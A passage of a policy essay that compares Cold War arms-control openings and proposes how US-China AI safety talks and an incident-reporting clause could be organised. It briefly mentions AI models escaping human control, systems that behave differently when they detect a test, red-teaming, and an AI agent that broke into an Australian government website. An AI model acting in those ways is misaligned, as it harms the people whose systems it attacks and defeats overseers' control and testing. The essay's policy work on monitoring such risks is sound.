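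An equal ceiling of 1,000 warheads would instead require the United States to give up 2,700 while allowing China to add 400. Washington would be no more willing to accept that than Beijing is to accept equal percentages. China's objection therefore reflects a real difference in forces, although it also suits a government that is expanding its arsenal and would rather not say how large it intends to make it. Inspections may be another obstacle, because a country with few missiles relies more on keeping their locations secret.

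## Did rival proposals cause the failures?

A bad opening can prevent an agreement only if the two governments would otherwise have signed one. The table shows how the talks opened in each of the main cases and which issue did most to block or limit the result.

| Case and first mover | How public | Rival plan | Main obstacle | Private channel | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Atomic plans, 1946** (US) | UN speech | Five days later | Whether the ban or control came first; the veto | Hardly any | No agreement |
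| **Disarmament offer, May 1955** (Soviet Union) | Closed subcommittee, then newspapers | Open Skies, ten weeks later | A nuclear ban nobody could verify; Washington no longer wanted its old terms | The subcommittee | No agreement |
| **Open Skies, July 1955** (US) | Summit speech | Already on the table | Flights with no promise of disarmament | Little used beforehand | No treaty until 1992 |
| **Test halt, March 1958** (Soviet Union) | Announcement | None at first; experts met three months later | Inspection of underground tests | Leaders' letters | Informal pause, then a partial ban in 1963 |
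| **Deep cuts, March 1977** (US) | Speech, with details given privately | None; Moscow held to the 1974 terms | Cuts in missiles that only Moscow had | Yes | SALT II in 1979, which the Senate never approved |
| **Zero option, November 1981** (US) | Televised speech | Soviet freeze | Whether NATO could have any new missiles | From July 1982 | Walkout in 1983, treaty in 1987 |
| **Walk in the woods, July 1982** (both negotiators) | Secret | None | Giving up the Pershing II; accepting new American missiles | The walk itself | Both governments dropped it |
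| **Abolition plan, January 1986** (Soviet Union) | Published after a day | Partial American reply after five weeks | Limits on SDI | Yes | Missile treaty in 1987, after Gorbachev dropped the link to SDI |
| **Short-range weapons, September 1991** (US) | Televised speech | Matching steps after eight days | None; both sides left out verification | No negotiation needed | Both sides withdrew weapons |
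| **UN resolutions on AI, 2024** (US) | Published draft | Chinese draft after three and a half months | None; neither text was binding | Consultations on the drafts | Both adopted by consensus |
| **Incident channel, September 2026** (US and China) | Announced once agreed | None | Rules for alerts; both sides left out chips | Yes | Agreed, with the rules unsettled |

Publicity alone does not explain which proposals succeeded and which failed. Bush's 1991 announcement was as public as any of these openings, and it got the quickest useful response. The walk in the woods was the most secret, and it failed.

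### What the comparisons can show

The negotiations over an atmospheric test ban are probably the best case for judging whether procedure matters, because Kennedy, Macmillan and Khrushchev failed to agree on a ban in 1961 but reached one in 1963. The 1963 talks were quieter and better organised, but recent tests and the Cuban missile crisis had also given both superpowers more reason to want a treaty. Agreement therefore didn't require new leaders, but comparing the two years can't establish how much the quieter method contributed.

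The Open Skies and zero option pairs are weaker evidence. In both, governments refused an idea and later accepted something similar, so the idea must have been acceptable in some circumstances. But by then the Soviet leadership, the military balance and the method of negotiating had all changed. Gorbachev's arrival could explain the missile treaty even if the procedure had not improved.

The walk in the woods shows that avoiding rival proposals is not enough. It is less useful for judging whether secrecy helps, because Reagan had already announced the zero option. On that question, it shows only that private talks may fail to undo public commitments. A fair test would need two governments that negotiated privately before either had published a proposal.

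Rival proposals don't always prevent agreement. In 2024, two governments each put forward a UN resolution, and both passed. But neither had to give up much to support the other's draft, so the votes are poor evidence about treaties that would limit what a country may build.

### Inspection as the cause

Something other than the opening proposals may have caused many of these failures. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Coe and Vaynman argue that the main obstacle is monitoring. An inspector who sees enough to catch cheating may also see enough to help his own country win a war. They call this the transparency-security trade-off.

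After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi officials obstructed inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that ran his personal security. American leaders took this as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam mostly feared the visits would help Washington overthrow him, which it was trying to do. A government can therefore refuse a proposal for a reason that its opponent mistakes for bad faith.

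In their model, one state may secretly build a weapon while another watches. If the first state admits no inspectors, a deal is possible when this condition holds:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the value the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or war, and so the most it can offer as a reward for honesty. The cheating state loses that reward if it finishes and reveals the weapon (probability λ in each period) or if foreign intelligence detects an unfinished programme (probability τ). G is how much better off the state would be with the weapon than if the other side caught and punished it. The programme costs k per period, and δ is the weight the state gives to the next period compared with this one.

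With invented values of S = 1, G = 3, λ = 0.2, k = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, the deal needs foreign intelligence to have at least a 36 per cent chance of detecting the programme in each period. If the weapon is more valuable (G = 4), the required chance rises to 61 per cent. If spies and satellites can't reach the required chance, the deal needs inspectors. The inspectors must not learn so much that their own government would do better by attacking or racing ahead than by keeping the deal. How either government presented its proposal doesn't affect these conditions.

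The great powers' talks between the world wars support the theory. They limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies could count battleships in a dockyard, whereas a factory making airliners could switch to making bombers. Britain also did not want inspectors to find out how low its military stocks had fallen. Much the same governments negotiated in each case, so their general attitude to disarmament can't easily explain the difference.

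Coe and Vaynman explain the 1987 missile treaty in a similar way. Once Washington realised it could not accept unlimited inspections at home, it asked for permanent access to only one Soviet missile factory. A sensor at the gate could identify a banned missile without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones made there. Soviet political leaders also concluded that their generals were resisting inspection largely to hide waste and incompetence.

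This explains the final treaty better than the earlier failure. In the autumn of 1983 Moscow would not let NATO keep even 100 of its 572 missiles, and better sensors could not have settled that disagreement. Coe and Vaynman also argue that satellites explain why the first round of SALT succeeded when the American proposal of 1964 to freeze missile and bomber forces had failed. But a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union well behind, and by the early 1970s it had largely caught up.

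Inspection demands can also be jokers, terms proposed because the other side is expected to reject them. American officials sometimes proposed inspections they would not have considered safe on their own territory, because they expected the Soviets to refuse and leave Washington with the moral high ground. One government may therefore find a dispute over monitoring useful even when the other sees it as a genuine obstacle.

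### Counting concessions

Some political scientists have tried to measure how negotiators respond to each other. They usually compare each new position with the previous one and record whether it moved towards the other side. Lloyd Jensen was one of the first to try this, in *Soviet-American Bargaining Behavior in the Postwar Disarmament Negotiations* (1963). He later collected data on 23 rounds of strategic arms talks held between 1969 and 1979.

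Stoll and McAndrew (1986), in *Negotiating Strategic Arms Control, 1969-1979*, used these later data to test two patterns. Under cooperative reciprocity, a government answers a concession with a concession and toughness with toughness. Under inverse reciprocity, it treats a concession as weakness and demands more, but gives ground when the other side is tough. Stoll and McAndrew programmed three versions of each pattern and compared their predictions with what the two governments did. The cooperative versions fitted more often, which is some evidence against the fear that an opponent will exploit whoever concedes first.

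Terrence Hopmann studied the test ban negotiations using content analysis, which involves sorting what delegates say into categories and counting the results. For example, a researcher would record a concession if a delegate lowered his demand from twelve inspections to eight, and a hostile remark if he accused the other side of lying. In *Trends in International Persuasion*, Hopmann and Walcott (1973) called their version Bargaining Process Analysis. They concluded that as international tension falls, delegates deal more with the task and less with their feelings about each other.

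Hopmann and Smith (1977), in *An Application of a Richardson Process Model*, studied the test ban talks using equations that researchers had often used to describe arms races. In a basic Richardson model, a government's behaviour depends on its rival's behaviour, its own earlier behaviour, and a fixed element such as an old grievance. In all four versions of the model they fitted, the other side's behaviour explained more of each government's behaviour than anything else in the equation.

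The two sides' responses to each other did not always bring them closer. *Bargaining Within and Between Alliances on MBFR* (Hopmann, 1978) reports Jensen's finding that positions in the test ban talks could move apart again as agreement came near, because the last concessions were often the hardest. The argument over inspections in early 1963 fits this description. According to The Harvard Crimson, Washington lowered its demand from 10 to 12 inspections a year to seven within weeks, and the talks then stalled.

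If negotiators react this strongly to each other, a hostile opening could set off a series of hostile replies. But the studies by Hopmann and Smith and by Stoll and McAndrew cover talks that produced treaties, so they can't show whether governments reacted differently in talks that failed. They also don't compare talks that began with rival plans to talks that didn't. Two governments may also become tougher at the same time because of an outside event, such as the shooting down of the U-2 in 1960, and in a simple equation this could look like a reaction.

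Counting concessions is also less reliable when offers are insincere. If a government drops one joker clause and later adds another, a researcher could easily record the first change as a concession and overlook the second. The data are better evidence of how delegations behaved towards each other than of whether they wanted a treaty.

### The sceptics' case

A government that wants a weapon badly enough to refuse any draft that would take it away will probably also publish plans that it expects its rival to refuse. Rival proposals and failed talks will then occur together, even though the proposals didn't cause the failure. Both result from the underlying conflict, so the talks could still fail if diplomats rewrote every opening proposal.

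Some American critics of arms control take this view today. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) ridicules the assumption that hostile governments will limit the forces they consider essential to their aims. It adds that the United States often complies with agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that the United States wants to preserve the existing order while its rivals want to upset it, and that these aims make meaningful arms control impossible.

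The sceptics can easily explain why talks failed in 1946, when Stalin was already building a bomb, and why the Soviet offer of May 1955 failed. But Trachtenberg's division between the United States and its rivals does not fit the 1955 case, because Washington abandoned its own terms. Washington also refused to join Gorbachev's test halt in 1985.

Wanting an advantage does not always rule out a deal either. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three reasons to negotiate: disarmament, stability and advantage. Maurer finds that American policymakers have usually pursued several at once, as Nixon's administration did in the 1972 treaty limiting ballistic missile defences. Two governments can sign the same treaty for different and even competing reasons, as long as each expects to be better off.

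The talks that led to the 1972 treaty also began without an agreed agenda. The Russian research organisation PIR Center (2024) recounts that the United States mainly wanted to limit missile defences, while Soviet officials at first considered defence moral and offence immoral. The two governments compromised by agreeing to negotiate on both, so neither had to accept the other's plan first.

The 1963 test ban greatly reduced fallout, though the arms race continued. In an essay published seven years later, The New York Review of Books dismissed even this success, calling disarmament negotiations a "theater of delusion" and the treaty the outstanding example. The complaint is fair about the arms race, but both sides can still prefer a limited treaty to nothing.

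### Where a better opening might have helped

*The Role of Process in Arms Control Negotiations* uses the test ban and the first round of SALT to argue, against the sceptics, that formal talks can obstruct an agreement even when politics and technology would allow one. A government's position becomes slow to change when every interested agency takes part in decisions. Delegations that deal with each other directly also worry about their status and their reputation as bargainers, which makes concessions harder.

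Hopmann explains how governments can miss a possible agreement. If both firmly declare minimum terms that don't overlap, they may break off the talks even though their real minimum terms do overlap. The first to concede also reveals that its declared minimum was not real, so the other side has less reason to believe the next one it declares. The models of public commitment discussed earlier give a similar result.

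SALT in 1977 is the clearest case where an agreement was available. Both governments had accepted the main ceilings at Vladivostok, and they signed a treaty with the same basic structure two years after Carter's failed proposal. His proposal therefore probably delayed an agreement without preventing it.

Moscow never disclosed its concession on SDI tests after Reykjavik. This is evidence that the two sides missed a chance to explore an agreement, but only weak evidence that they would have reached one.

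The test ban talks of 1962 and 1963 are harder to judge. The misunderstanding between Dean and Kuznetsov made a small gap over the number of inspections more difficult to close, but there may have been no number that both Khrushchev and two-thirds of the Senate would have accepted.

Conflicting interests therefore seem to explain most of the outright failures, while the opening proposals explain part of the delay and perhaps some of the gaps in the treaties that followed. None of these cases proves that a rival proposal by itself permanently prevented an agreement. That would be very difficult to prove, because we can't know how the 1977 talks would have gone if the American plan had been more modest.

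### The problem of famous failures

Historians write a great deal about Baruch because his plan was ambitious, public and unsuccessful. They write less about quiet talks that settled smaller matters, and about opening proposals that worked. In November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, publicly named the battleships that the United States, Britain and Japan should scrap, and the naval treaty followed within three months. A list of cases with more openings like his would make public proposals look less harmful.

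Governments are also more likely to publish proposals when they expect a refusal. This can produce a misleading pattern even in a complete list of negotiations. In an invented set of 100 negotiations, 50 are hopeless and 50 are promising. The hopeless ones always fail and 80 per cent of the promising ones succeed, regardless of what anyone publishes. Governments publish rival plans in 40 of the hopeless cases and 10 of the promising ones.

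Eight of the 50 negotiations with rival plans succeed (16 per cent), compared with 32 of the 50 without them (64 per cent). Rival plans appear to reduce the success rate by 48 percentage points, although in this example they have no effect. To find their real effect, a researcher would have to know how promising each negotiation was before it opened, and governments often keep the best evidence on that in files closed for decades.

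Whether a case counts as a failure depends on when one looks. CNA describes the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 as a success that ended in failure, yet the same talks led to the 1963 test ban treaty. Open Skies was a failure for more than thirty years, then became a working treaty, which both the United States and Russia have since left.

### When an opening proposal is likely to do damage

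The evidence is too thin to say how often an opening proposal ruins talks. The cases and models do suggest when it is most likely to delay an agreement or make one harder to reach, especially if several of these conditions hold at once:

- **Both governments would accept some agreement, but neither knows the other's real minimum.** If they have no acceptable agreement to find, as was probably true in 1946, a better opening can't produce one.
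- **Both leaders have published demands that they would suffer politically for dropping.** If only one has done so, the other may be able to give way.
- **The plan makes a solvable problem depend on an unsolved one.** Gorbachev did this when he tied the missiles in Europe to SDI. In 1955 the Soviet Union had done the reverse by separating a test ban from general disarmament, which *Bargaining for test ban treaties* identifies as the start of its retreat from the all-or-nothing position it had taken over the Baruch Plan.
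- **The plan reopens terms that both sides had already accepted.** Carter's deep cuts did this in 1977.
- **The other side has to expose or give up something important first.** Baruch's plan and Gromyko's both required this in 1946.
- **The negotiators have no agreed record of what each has offered.** This caused trouble for Dean and Kuznetsov in 1962 and for Nitze and Kvitsinsky in 1983.

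## How to organise US-China talks on AI

Neither Washington nor Beijing has published a plan to limit what the other may build, so neither leader has one to defend. The two governments can still settle how they will talk before they argue over terms. They have agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel but have announced no rules for the channel.

### How much to ask of the talks

American specialists disagree about whether the two governments should negotiate at all. In a Brookings commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want a modest exchange between technical experts, without trading concessions. Each country would adopt the safety measures it thought sensible, whatever the other did. They call this "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Their model is the 2024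 pledge to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons. They say both governments already wanted to do this, so they negotiated only when and how to announce it.

MacCarthy and Schonander were responding to people who wanted more from the talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wanted agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, to a lesser extent, American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, wanted the two governments to define red lines on issues such as cyber operations and model theft.

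*AI Dialogue with China*, a paper from the free-market Washington think tank R Street, advises talking but signing nothing. It cites two warnings from history. Japan left the naval treaty system in 1934, after the other navies had spent years planning around its limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest germ weapons programmes in history. The Soviet case is the stronger warning, because the convention had no inspections, whereas the naval limits restrained Japan too while they lasted. R Street also praises the Cold War hot line, although Washington and Moscow created it by signing a memorandum. A promise to report AI accidents would not slow American or Chinese research, so it would carry little of the risk that R Street describes.

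In the Carnegie commentary *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) rejects any "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would loosen export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. He thinks a grand bargain is neither realistic nor desirable, and would start with how to test models for extreme risks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* forecasts a layered process of at least one to two years, with technical channels between expert bodies, political oversight, and narrow measures to build confidence.

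Chinese commentators writing about the November round were more willing to discuss obligations for governments that learn of an incident and for developers about to release a model. They were not making official proposals, and Xi's calls for dialogue and joint work against misuse commit him to much less.

Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, polled 13 people for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in talks with China. The other six worked on AI safety, mostly through Track II talks (unofficial meetings of experts). Each rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 on how much cooperation would reduce serious risks, and on how likely a government dialogue was to make progress.

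The two groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable. But the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress, which were nuclear risk and using new models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The topics with the highest combined scores were AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or explosives, biosecurity controls on models, dangers from non-state actors, and nuclear risk. Kimmel found his respondents through his own contacts and referrals, so the poll is only a rough guide.

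These writers disagree more about the goal of the talks than about how to begin them. Nearly all of them would start by exchanging information about shared dangers. For those who want no negotiation, the incident channel is the hardest measure to set up, because a deadline for reporting incidents is useful only if both governments have accepted it.

### The agenda and private soundings

Before either side drafts terms, the two governments should agree on which subjects the talks will cover and where to discuss the rest. In Geneva in 2024, the two delegations came to discuss different subjects. MacCarthy and Schonander, McGuire, and Kimmel would all keep chip controls out of the safety talks, and Kimmel notes that the two governments already discuss those controls in economic channels.

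MacCarthy and Schonander would also leave out two demands, one that each side could easily make. Washington should not press China to give up open-source models, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry. Beijing should not expect access to the most capable American models. Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Claude Mythos, a model that had found many unknown weaknesses in software. Triolo calls such access "politically radioactive". Dropping both demands would look fairer than dropping only one.

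Leaving chips off the agenda would be a bigger concession for Beijing than for Washington, because Beijing wants to discuss chips most. It may therefore send less senior officials, or raise the subject anyway. One complaint about chips in an opening speech is normal, but the agenda has failed if a delegation refuses to discuss testing until the other side discusses chips.

Cybersecurity is urgent, but the Asia Society considers it especially sensitive because of Chinese operations against American infrastructure. Biological and nuclear dangers may be easier to discuss first, since neither government wants terrorists to get help with biological or nuclear weapons.

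Once officials have an agenda, they can test ideas privately before anyone publishes a plan. Unofficial talks have already done some of this. Brookings and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue since 2019, which *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) credits with helping to prepare the Geneva meeting.

Sounding out the other side privately helps only if the government is willing to change its plan afterwards, which Carter's was not in 1977. Soundings can also alarm allies, as Stassen's paper did in 1957, so governments whose interests are at stake should see any written terms before the other side does. Negotiators should exchange short notes of each conversation on the same day. If the notes differ about who suggested what, or if a newspaper attributes a private idea to the other side, they should correct the record before continuing.

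### Who should attend

Singer blames the Geneva failure partly on American technical experts having faced Chinese diplomats, as do MacCarthy and Schonander. The Asia Society says instead that generalists from diplomacy and the National Security Council staffed the channel, and that neither side sent institutions with both the skill to assess advanced models and authority over them.

That combination is hard to find in either government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has the most model testers in the American government. It tests models under voluntary agreements with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, but it can't block a release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head after four days. China has no single equivalent. Several institutes in the China AI Safety and Development Association test models, but the association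 itself does not. The Chinese Foreign Ministry can speak for China abroad but can't direct the agencies that run industry, planning and security.

R Street objects to Bessent as the American lead, arguing that the Treasury should not set technical norms for AI. The objection is fair if Treasury officials do the technical work. But Trump listens to Bessent, who already negotiates with He Lifeng, so removing him might leave the experts with nobody to approve what they agree on. Each side would do better with a political lead and a standing technical team under that lead. The American team could include CAISI and the Energy Department, whose laboratories have run classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024.

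AI companies know their models best, and Singer wants Washington to work closely with them while remembering that they have interests of their own. The companies could advise before and after meetings without taking part in them. Adding experts means more people might reveal a secret, so each team needs written limits on what it may share. The arrangement is failing if the experts change at every meeting, or if they have to refer even simple questions to their governments.

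### Agreeing on definitions and tests

The 1958 experts' conference worked because neither government yet knew which technical answer it needed. AI experts would likewise do best to compare definitions and tests before anyone proposes limits based on them. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee revised in September 2025, already grades risks and covers both the misuse of AI for weapons and loss of control. The Asia Society suggests it as a reference for technical talks. American testers could identify where their own categories differ from the framework's.

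The two sides may use the same words to mean different things. Xi has called for "secure and controllable" AI, but Kimmel warns that such phrases can refer either to protecting users or to protecting a country's own technology from foreign threats. Working through examples would help more than writing a dictionary of terms. Each team could grade the same ten hypothetical accidents separately and then compare answers.

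The two sides could also compare testing methods. Singer suggests discussing how to organise red teams, the groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. He would not let either side share specialised biological knowledge or its methods for getting models to disclose sensitive data. At a Brookings event reported in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Sheehan proposed work on containing models and on testing systems that may behave differently when they detect a test. There is already some common ground, as Singer reports that an Anthropic co-founder found the Shanghai AI Lab's results on extreme risks similar to his own company's.

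This work takes time, and a rival could learn something useful from it. It has gone wrong when scientists rejected evidence on their government's instructions, as Soviet scientists did in the second round of test ban talks.

### Why AI is harder to limit than missiles

Agreements on AI need technical annexes that experts can revise, and a date for reviewing the rest, because AI changes much faster than missiles do. Missiles take years to design and build, so a treaty can list them by type. China Daily cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that the best Chinese AI models trailed American ones on benchmark scores by 15 per cent early in 2026, 9 per cent in May and about 3 per cent by October. A limit designed around the gap early in the year would have been out of date by the autumn.

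Governments owned the missiles, but private companies develop most advanced AI. A president can order his navy to bring warheads ashore, as Bush did in 1991, but he may need a new law to make a company report an accident. Once a company has released a model for anyone to download, neither it nor its government can recall every copy.

Verification is the largest difference between AI and earlier arms control. R Street points out that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. The number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, is a poor guide to what the model can do, and a research programme that breaks a treaty may look just like one that obeys it. Inspectors could count the chips in a large data centre, but this would not show what the centre was training. To find out, they might need access to the model itself, which is a file they could copy, whereas an inspector at a missile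 factory gate could not leave with a working missile. This makes Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security especially severe for AI.

Reports of accidents are easier to check. If an American model breaks into Chinese computers, Chinese investigators may find out on their own, so the US government would risk being caught if it hid the incident. Investigators would miss some incidents, but the chance of discovery gives both governments a reason to report accidents.

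A recent exchange between two American companies shows why the choice of measure matters. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI laboratories agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely next pieces of text.

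Four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to cooperate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought that using it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results.

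A perplexity limit would mainly restrain developers who improve their models by making them better at predicting text, leaving more room for those who rely more on reinforcement learning. The choice of test text would matter too, since a model trained mostly on Chinese might do badly on English. Whoever proposes the measure may therefore gain an advantage before anyone suggests a specific limit, much as Vyshinsky did by proposing equal percentage cuts to unequal armies. American and Chinese experts should try several measures on the same models before either government proposes a limit.

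### One shared draft

When the two governments are ready to write terms, they could use the one-text procedure, which Nitze's walk in the woods resembled. Simmons, in *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text*, traces the method to Fisher, a Harvard law professor, and recommends it for complex negotiations. Her evidence comes largely from his writings and colleagues, who had reason to think well of it. The procedure works like this:

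1. A drafter who is not arguing for either side asks what each needs and why.
2. The drafter writes a rough text and presents it as nobody's proposal.
3. The parties say what is wrong with the text and why. They don't rewrite it, and they don't have to accept any part of it yet.
4. The drafter revises the text and asks for more criticism, as many times as necessary.
5. When the drafter can't improve the text further, each party answers yes or no to the whole of it.

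*Overview of the One-Text Procedure* describes a method in which a single person or team does all the drafting and asks the parties to explain why a draft is unacceptable. This avoids much of the trouble with rival proposals. Negotiators can criticise the text without making a concession, and their leaders have no published plan to abandon. *Try the One Text Procedure when negotiating* (2012) points out that negotiators can also attack a clause without insulting the other party, because the other party did not write it.

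The best-known case of negotiating from a single text is the summit at Camp David, the American presidential retreat, from 5 to 17 September 1978. President Carter brought together Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel, whose countries had fought four wars. According to *"Getting Control" at Camp David (June–September 1978)*, he chose the place partly because it let him control the flow of information. He also insisted on keeping control of the text and rewrote every draft.

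Sadat still opened with a plan of his own. The first American draft is dated 10 September, according to William Quandt's history of the summit, reissued by Brookings (2016). From then on the three delegations worked mainly from American texts. According to the State Department, Carter and a few senior advisers dealt with the leaders, while a team of American experts kept in touch with the other delegations and drafted language to bridge their differences. The summit produced two frameworks. One led to a peace treaty between Egypt and Israel in 1979. The other, on the West Bank and Gaza, was never carried out in full.

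The State Department found no official notes of many of Carter's long meetings with the two delegations. Carter left believing that Begin had promised to stop building settlements while talks on Palestinian self-rule continued, but Begin said he had promised to stop for only three months. A single text does not prevent such disputes if it leaves out an important promise.

The Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea used a looser version with far more countries. It opened in 1973 with a long list of issues and many competing proposals, but no draft treaty. Lake, in *Report on the Third Session of the U.N. Conference*, says delegates turned to a single text in 1975 after six weeks of deadlock. They asked the chairmen of the three main committees to write one part each. The chairmen could choose among the existing proposals or write something new (United Nations, 2014). Lake doubted that the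 single text had much improved the prospects of a treaty.

In the United Nations' *Informal Single Negotiating Text* (1975), the conference president described the text as a "procedural device" that would not prejudice any delegation's position. Delegations could submit amendments, which Fisher's stricter method does not allow, but in practice they found the text hard to change. From 1977 the chairmen revised it only when a change had "widespread and substantial support". A delegation could reserve its position on one clause until it was satisfied with others that were vital to it.

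Delegates could not vote on matters of substance until a two-thirds majority had decided that further efforts at consensus were useless, which happened in April 1982. The United States then requested a recorded vote, and delegates adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it and has never joined. The procedure turned rival proposals into a treaty that most countries accepted, but it took seven years and did not win over the United States, which disliked the terms on seabed mining.

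This procedure gives drafters considerable control over the agenda. Some critics thought the Law of the Sea text favoured coastal states over landlocked ones. The United States and China also have no mediator to draft for them, as Carter did at Camp David, and would probably reject one. They could appoint two drafters, one from each country, who would issue texts only jointly. Both governments would have to authorise this in advance, because Nitze's 1982 package failed after he wrote it without approval. If either delegation starts circulating its own complete texts, or if officials refer to "the American paragraph" and "the Chinese paragraph", the two sides have gone back to rival proposals.

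### An incident clause in three revisions

To illustrate how the method could work for the incident channel, suppose each government has privately prepared a clause on when to notify the other.

| | American draft | Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Any serious incident involving a model developed in the reporting country, including altered copies | A major incident that harms the other country's security or interests |
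| **Deadline** | 24 hours after the incident | Promptly, once the authorities have confirmed the facts |
| **Confidentiality** | The receiving country may share the report with allies and companies | Both countries keep the report secret and never use it to justify restrictions on companies |

Each draft has a term that the other side could see as a joker, a clause included to make them reject the proposal. Chinese developers release most of their models for download, so the American clause on altered copies would mainly affect them. The Chinese clause on restrictions could stop the United States from tightening chip controls after an accident.

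The two drafters put both versions aside and ask what worries each government. The Americans fear that an attack could spread through their banks while officials in Beijing are still confirming the facts. The Chinese fear that an honest report will become evidence for sanctions, and that Washington will blame them for what a stranger does with a Chinese model.

Under the first revision, a government that learns a model has entered or disrupted computers in the other country without permission must report it within 72 hours. The receiving government may use the report only to limit the damage.

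The Americans object that 72 hours is too long to wait after a cyberattack, and that the trigger would miss a model that helped someone make a biological weapon. The Chinese object that 72 hours is too short to establish a cause. The drafters therefore decide to ask for two reports, a quick one and a later one on the cause.

Under the second revision, a government sends a short alert within 12 hours and a fuller report within 14 days. These are now also required when a model has escaped human control or helped someone with weapons. Sending an alert is not an admission of responsibility, and the government that receives it may warn the operators of threatened systems.

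The Americans now object that a company could keep an incident from its government for weeks, and the 12 hours would never start. The Chinese object that Washington could still cite an alert when it imposes a penalty, and that they can't report on altered models they know nothing about.

**Third revision.** The drafters add a duty for companies, limit the government's duty to what it knows, and separate the alert from other evidence. The text now reads:

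1. Each government will alert the other when its contact office has good reason to believe that an AI model has entered or disrupted computers in the other country without permission, has given someone substantial help towards a weapon of mass destruction, or is operating outside human control and could reach the other country. This applies whoever altered the model, but creates no duty to search for altered copies.
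2. The office will send a first alert within 12 hours and a fuller report within 14 days. Each government will require its AI developers to tell the office about such events within 24 hours of discovering them.
3. The receiving government may warn the operators of threatened systems, but will not publish the alert or name its source without consent. An alert is not an admission of responsibility or grounds for a penalty. Each government may still act on information it obtains in other ways.

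The drafters now ask for a yes or no on the whole clause. If everyone obeyed the rule, the Americans would hear about an incident within 36 hours of a Chinese company discovering it. The Chinese would get protection for honest reports, but not immunity from chip controls. A line on definitions could state that "SI" in the English text and "AI" in the Chinese text mean the same thing.

The clause still has weak points. Washington could claim it learned the facts from its own intelligence, and Beijing might find that hard to disprove. Officials could also disagree about what counts as "substantial help". The clause would not clearly cover the OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, because Australia is not a party and the agent may not have been able to reach China. The two governments would have to discuss such warning signs at their regular expert meetings.

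### Small steps that each side can match

The governments can start before any clause is finished, with steps that each has the authority to take alone, as the presidents did in 1991. One could name its contact office and invite the other to do the same. They could then test the line every month to check that someone answers. During the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a line set up for such crises, but Kimmel reports that the Chinese military did not connect the call.

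Kyle Chan of Brookings recommends "selective sharing", according to China Daily. The two sides would begin by sharing limited information about incidents, some of it already public, instead of first negotiating detailed rules on disclosure. For example, each could describe one accident and what its investigators learned. The other could judge whether the account was candid by comparing it with published evidence.

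The US and China could also follow up the Shenzhen meeting by publishing matching sentences on when humans must be involved in military decisions made by AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same sentence, he said AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A drone firing on a single vehicle would fall under the first phrase but perhaps not the second. The official Chinese account mentions only keeping AI under human control.

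Each step should be something the other side can observe. In 2015 Xi and President Obama promised not to knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. Whether either side kept the promise depended on its intent, and Kimmel notes that neither trusted the other to judge that. Small steps also tempt governments to offer only what requires no sacrifice. The exchange becomes publicity if every step is something the government had already done.

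A political crisis could also interrupt the talks. After Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended several military dialogues and talks on climate change. The two governments should agree early that the incident channel will stay open when other talks stop.

### What to publish, and when

The governments should publish the agenda, the dates and the names of the lead officials before a meeting, and any agreed text soon after it. They should keep drafts private until then. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent described an agreement on military AI in a television interview, but the two governments published no common text to check his account against.

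Public statements can also limit what a leader is able to sign later. Trump has rejected global regulation of AI. He could still accept a bilateral reporting rule, but would find that harder if Beijing announced the rule as the start of global regulation.

Private drafting excludes other countries with a legitimate interest. An attack by a badly controlled model would hurt allies too, and they might distrust an agreement they first read about in the news. Washington could brief them on each subject before a meeting and show them any clause that affects them. Beijing could do the same for the members of its Shanghai organisation. These briefings would increase the risk of leaks, but that risk is worth taking for terms that need other countries' help.

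The public can contribute without seeing every draft. After the May summit, Washington asked for public comments on a new trade body with China, and Kimmel suggests doing the same for AI safety. Companies and researchers could say which dangers neither country can handle alone. If an agreement required a new law, such as one imposing the reporting duty in the example, legislators should see the draft while the negotiators can still change it.

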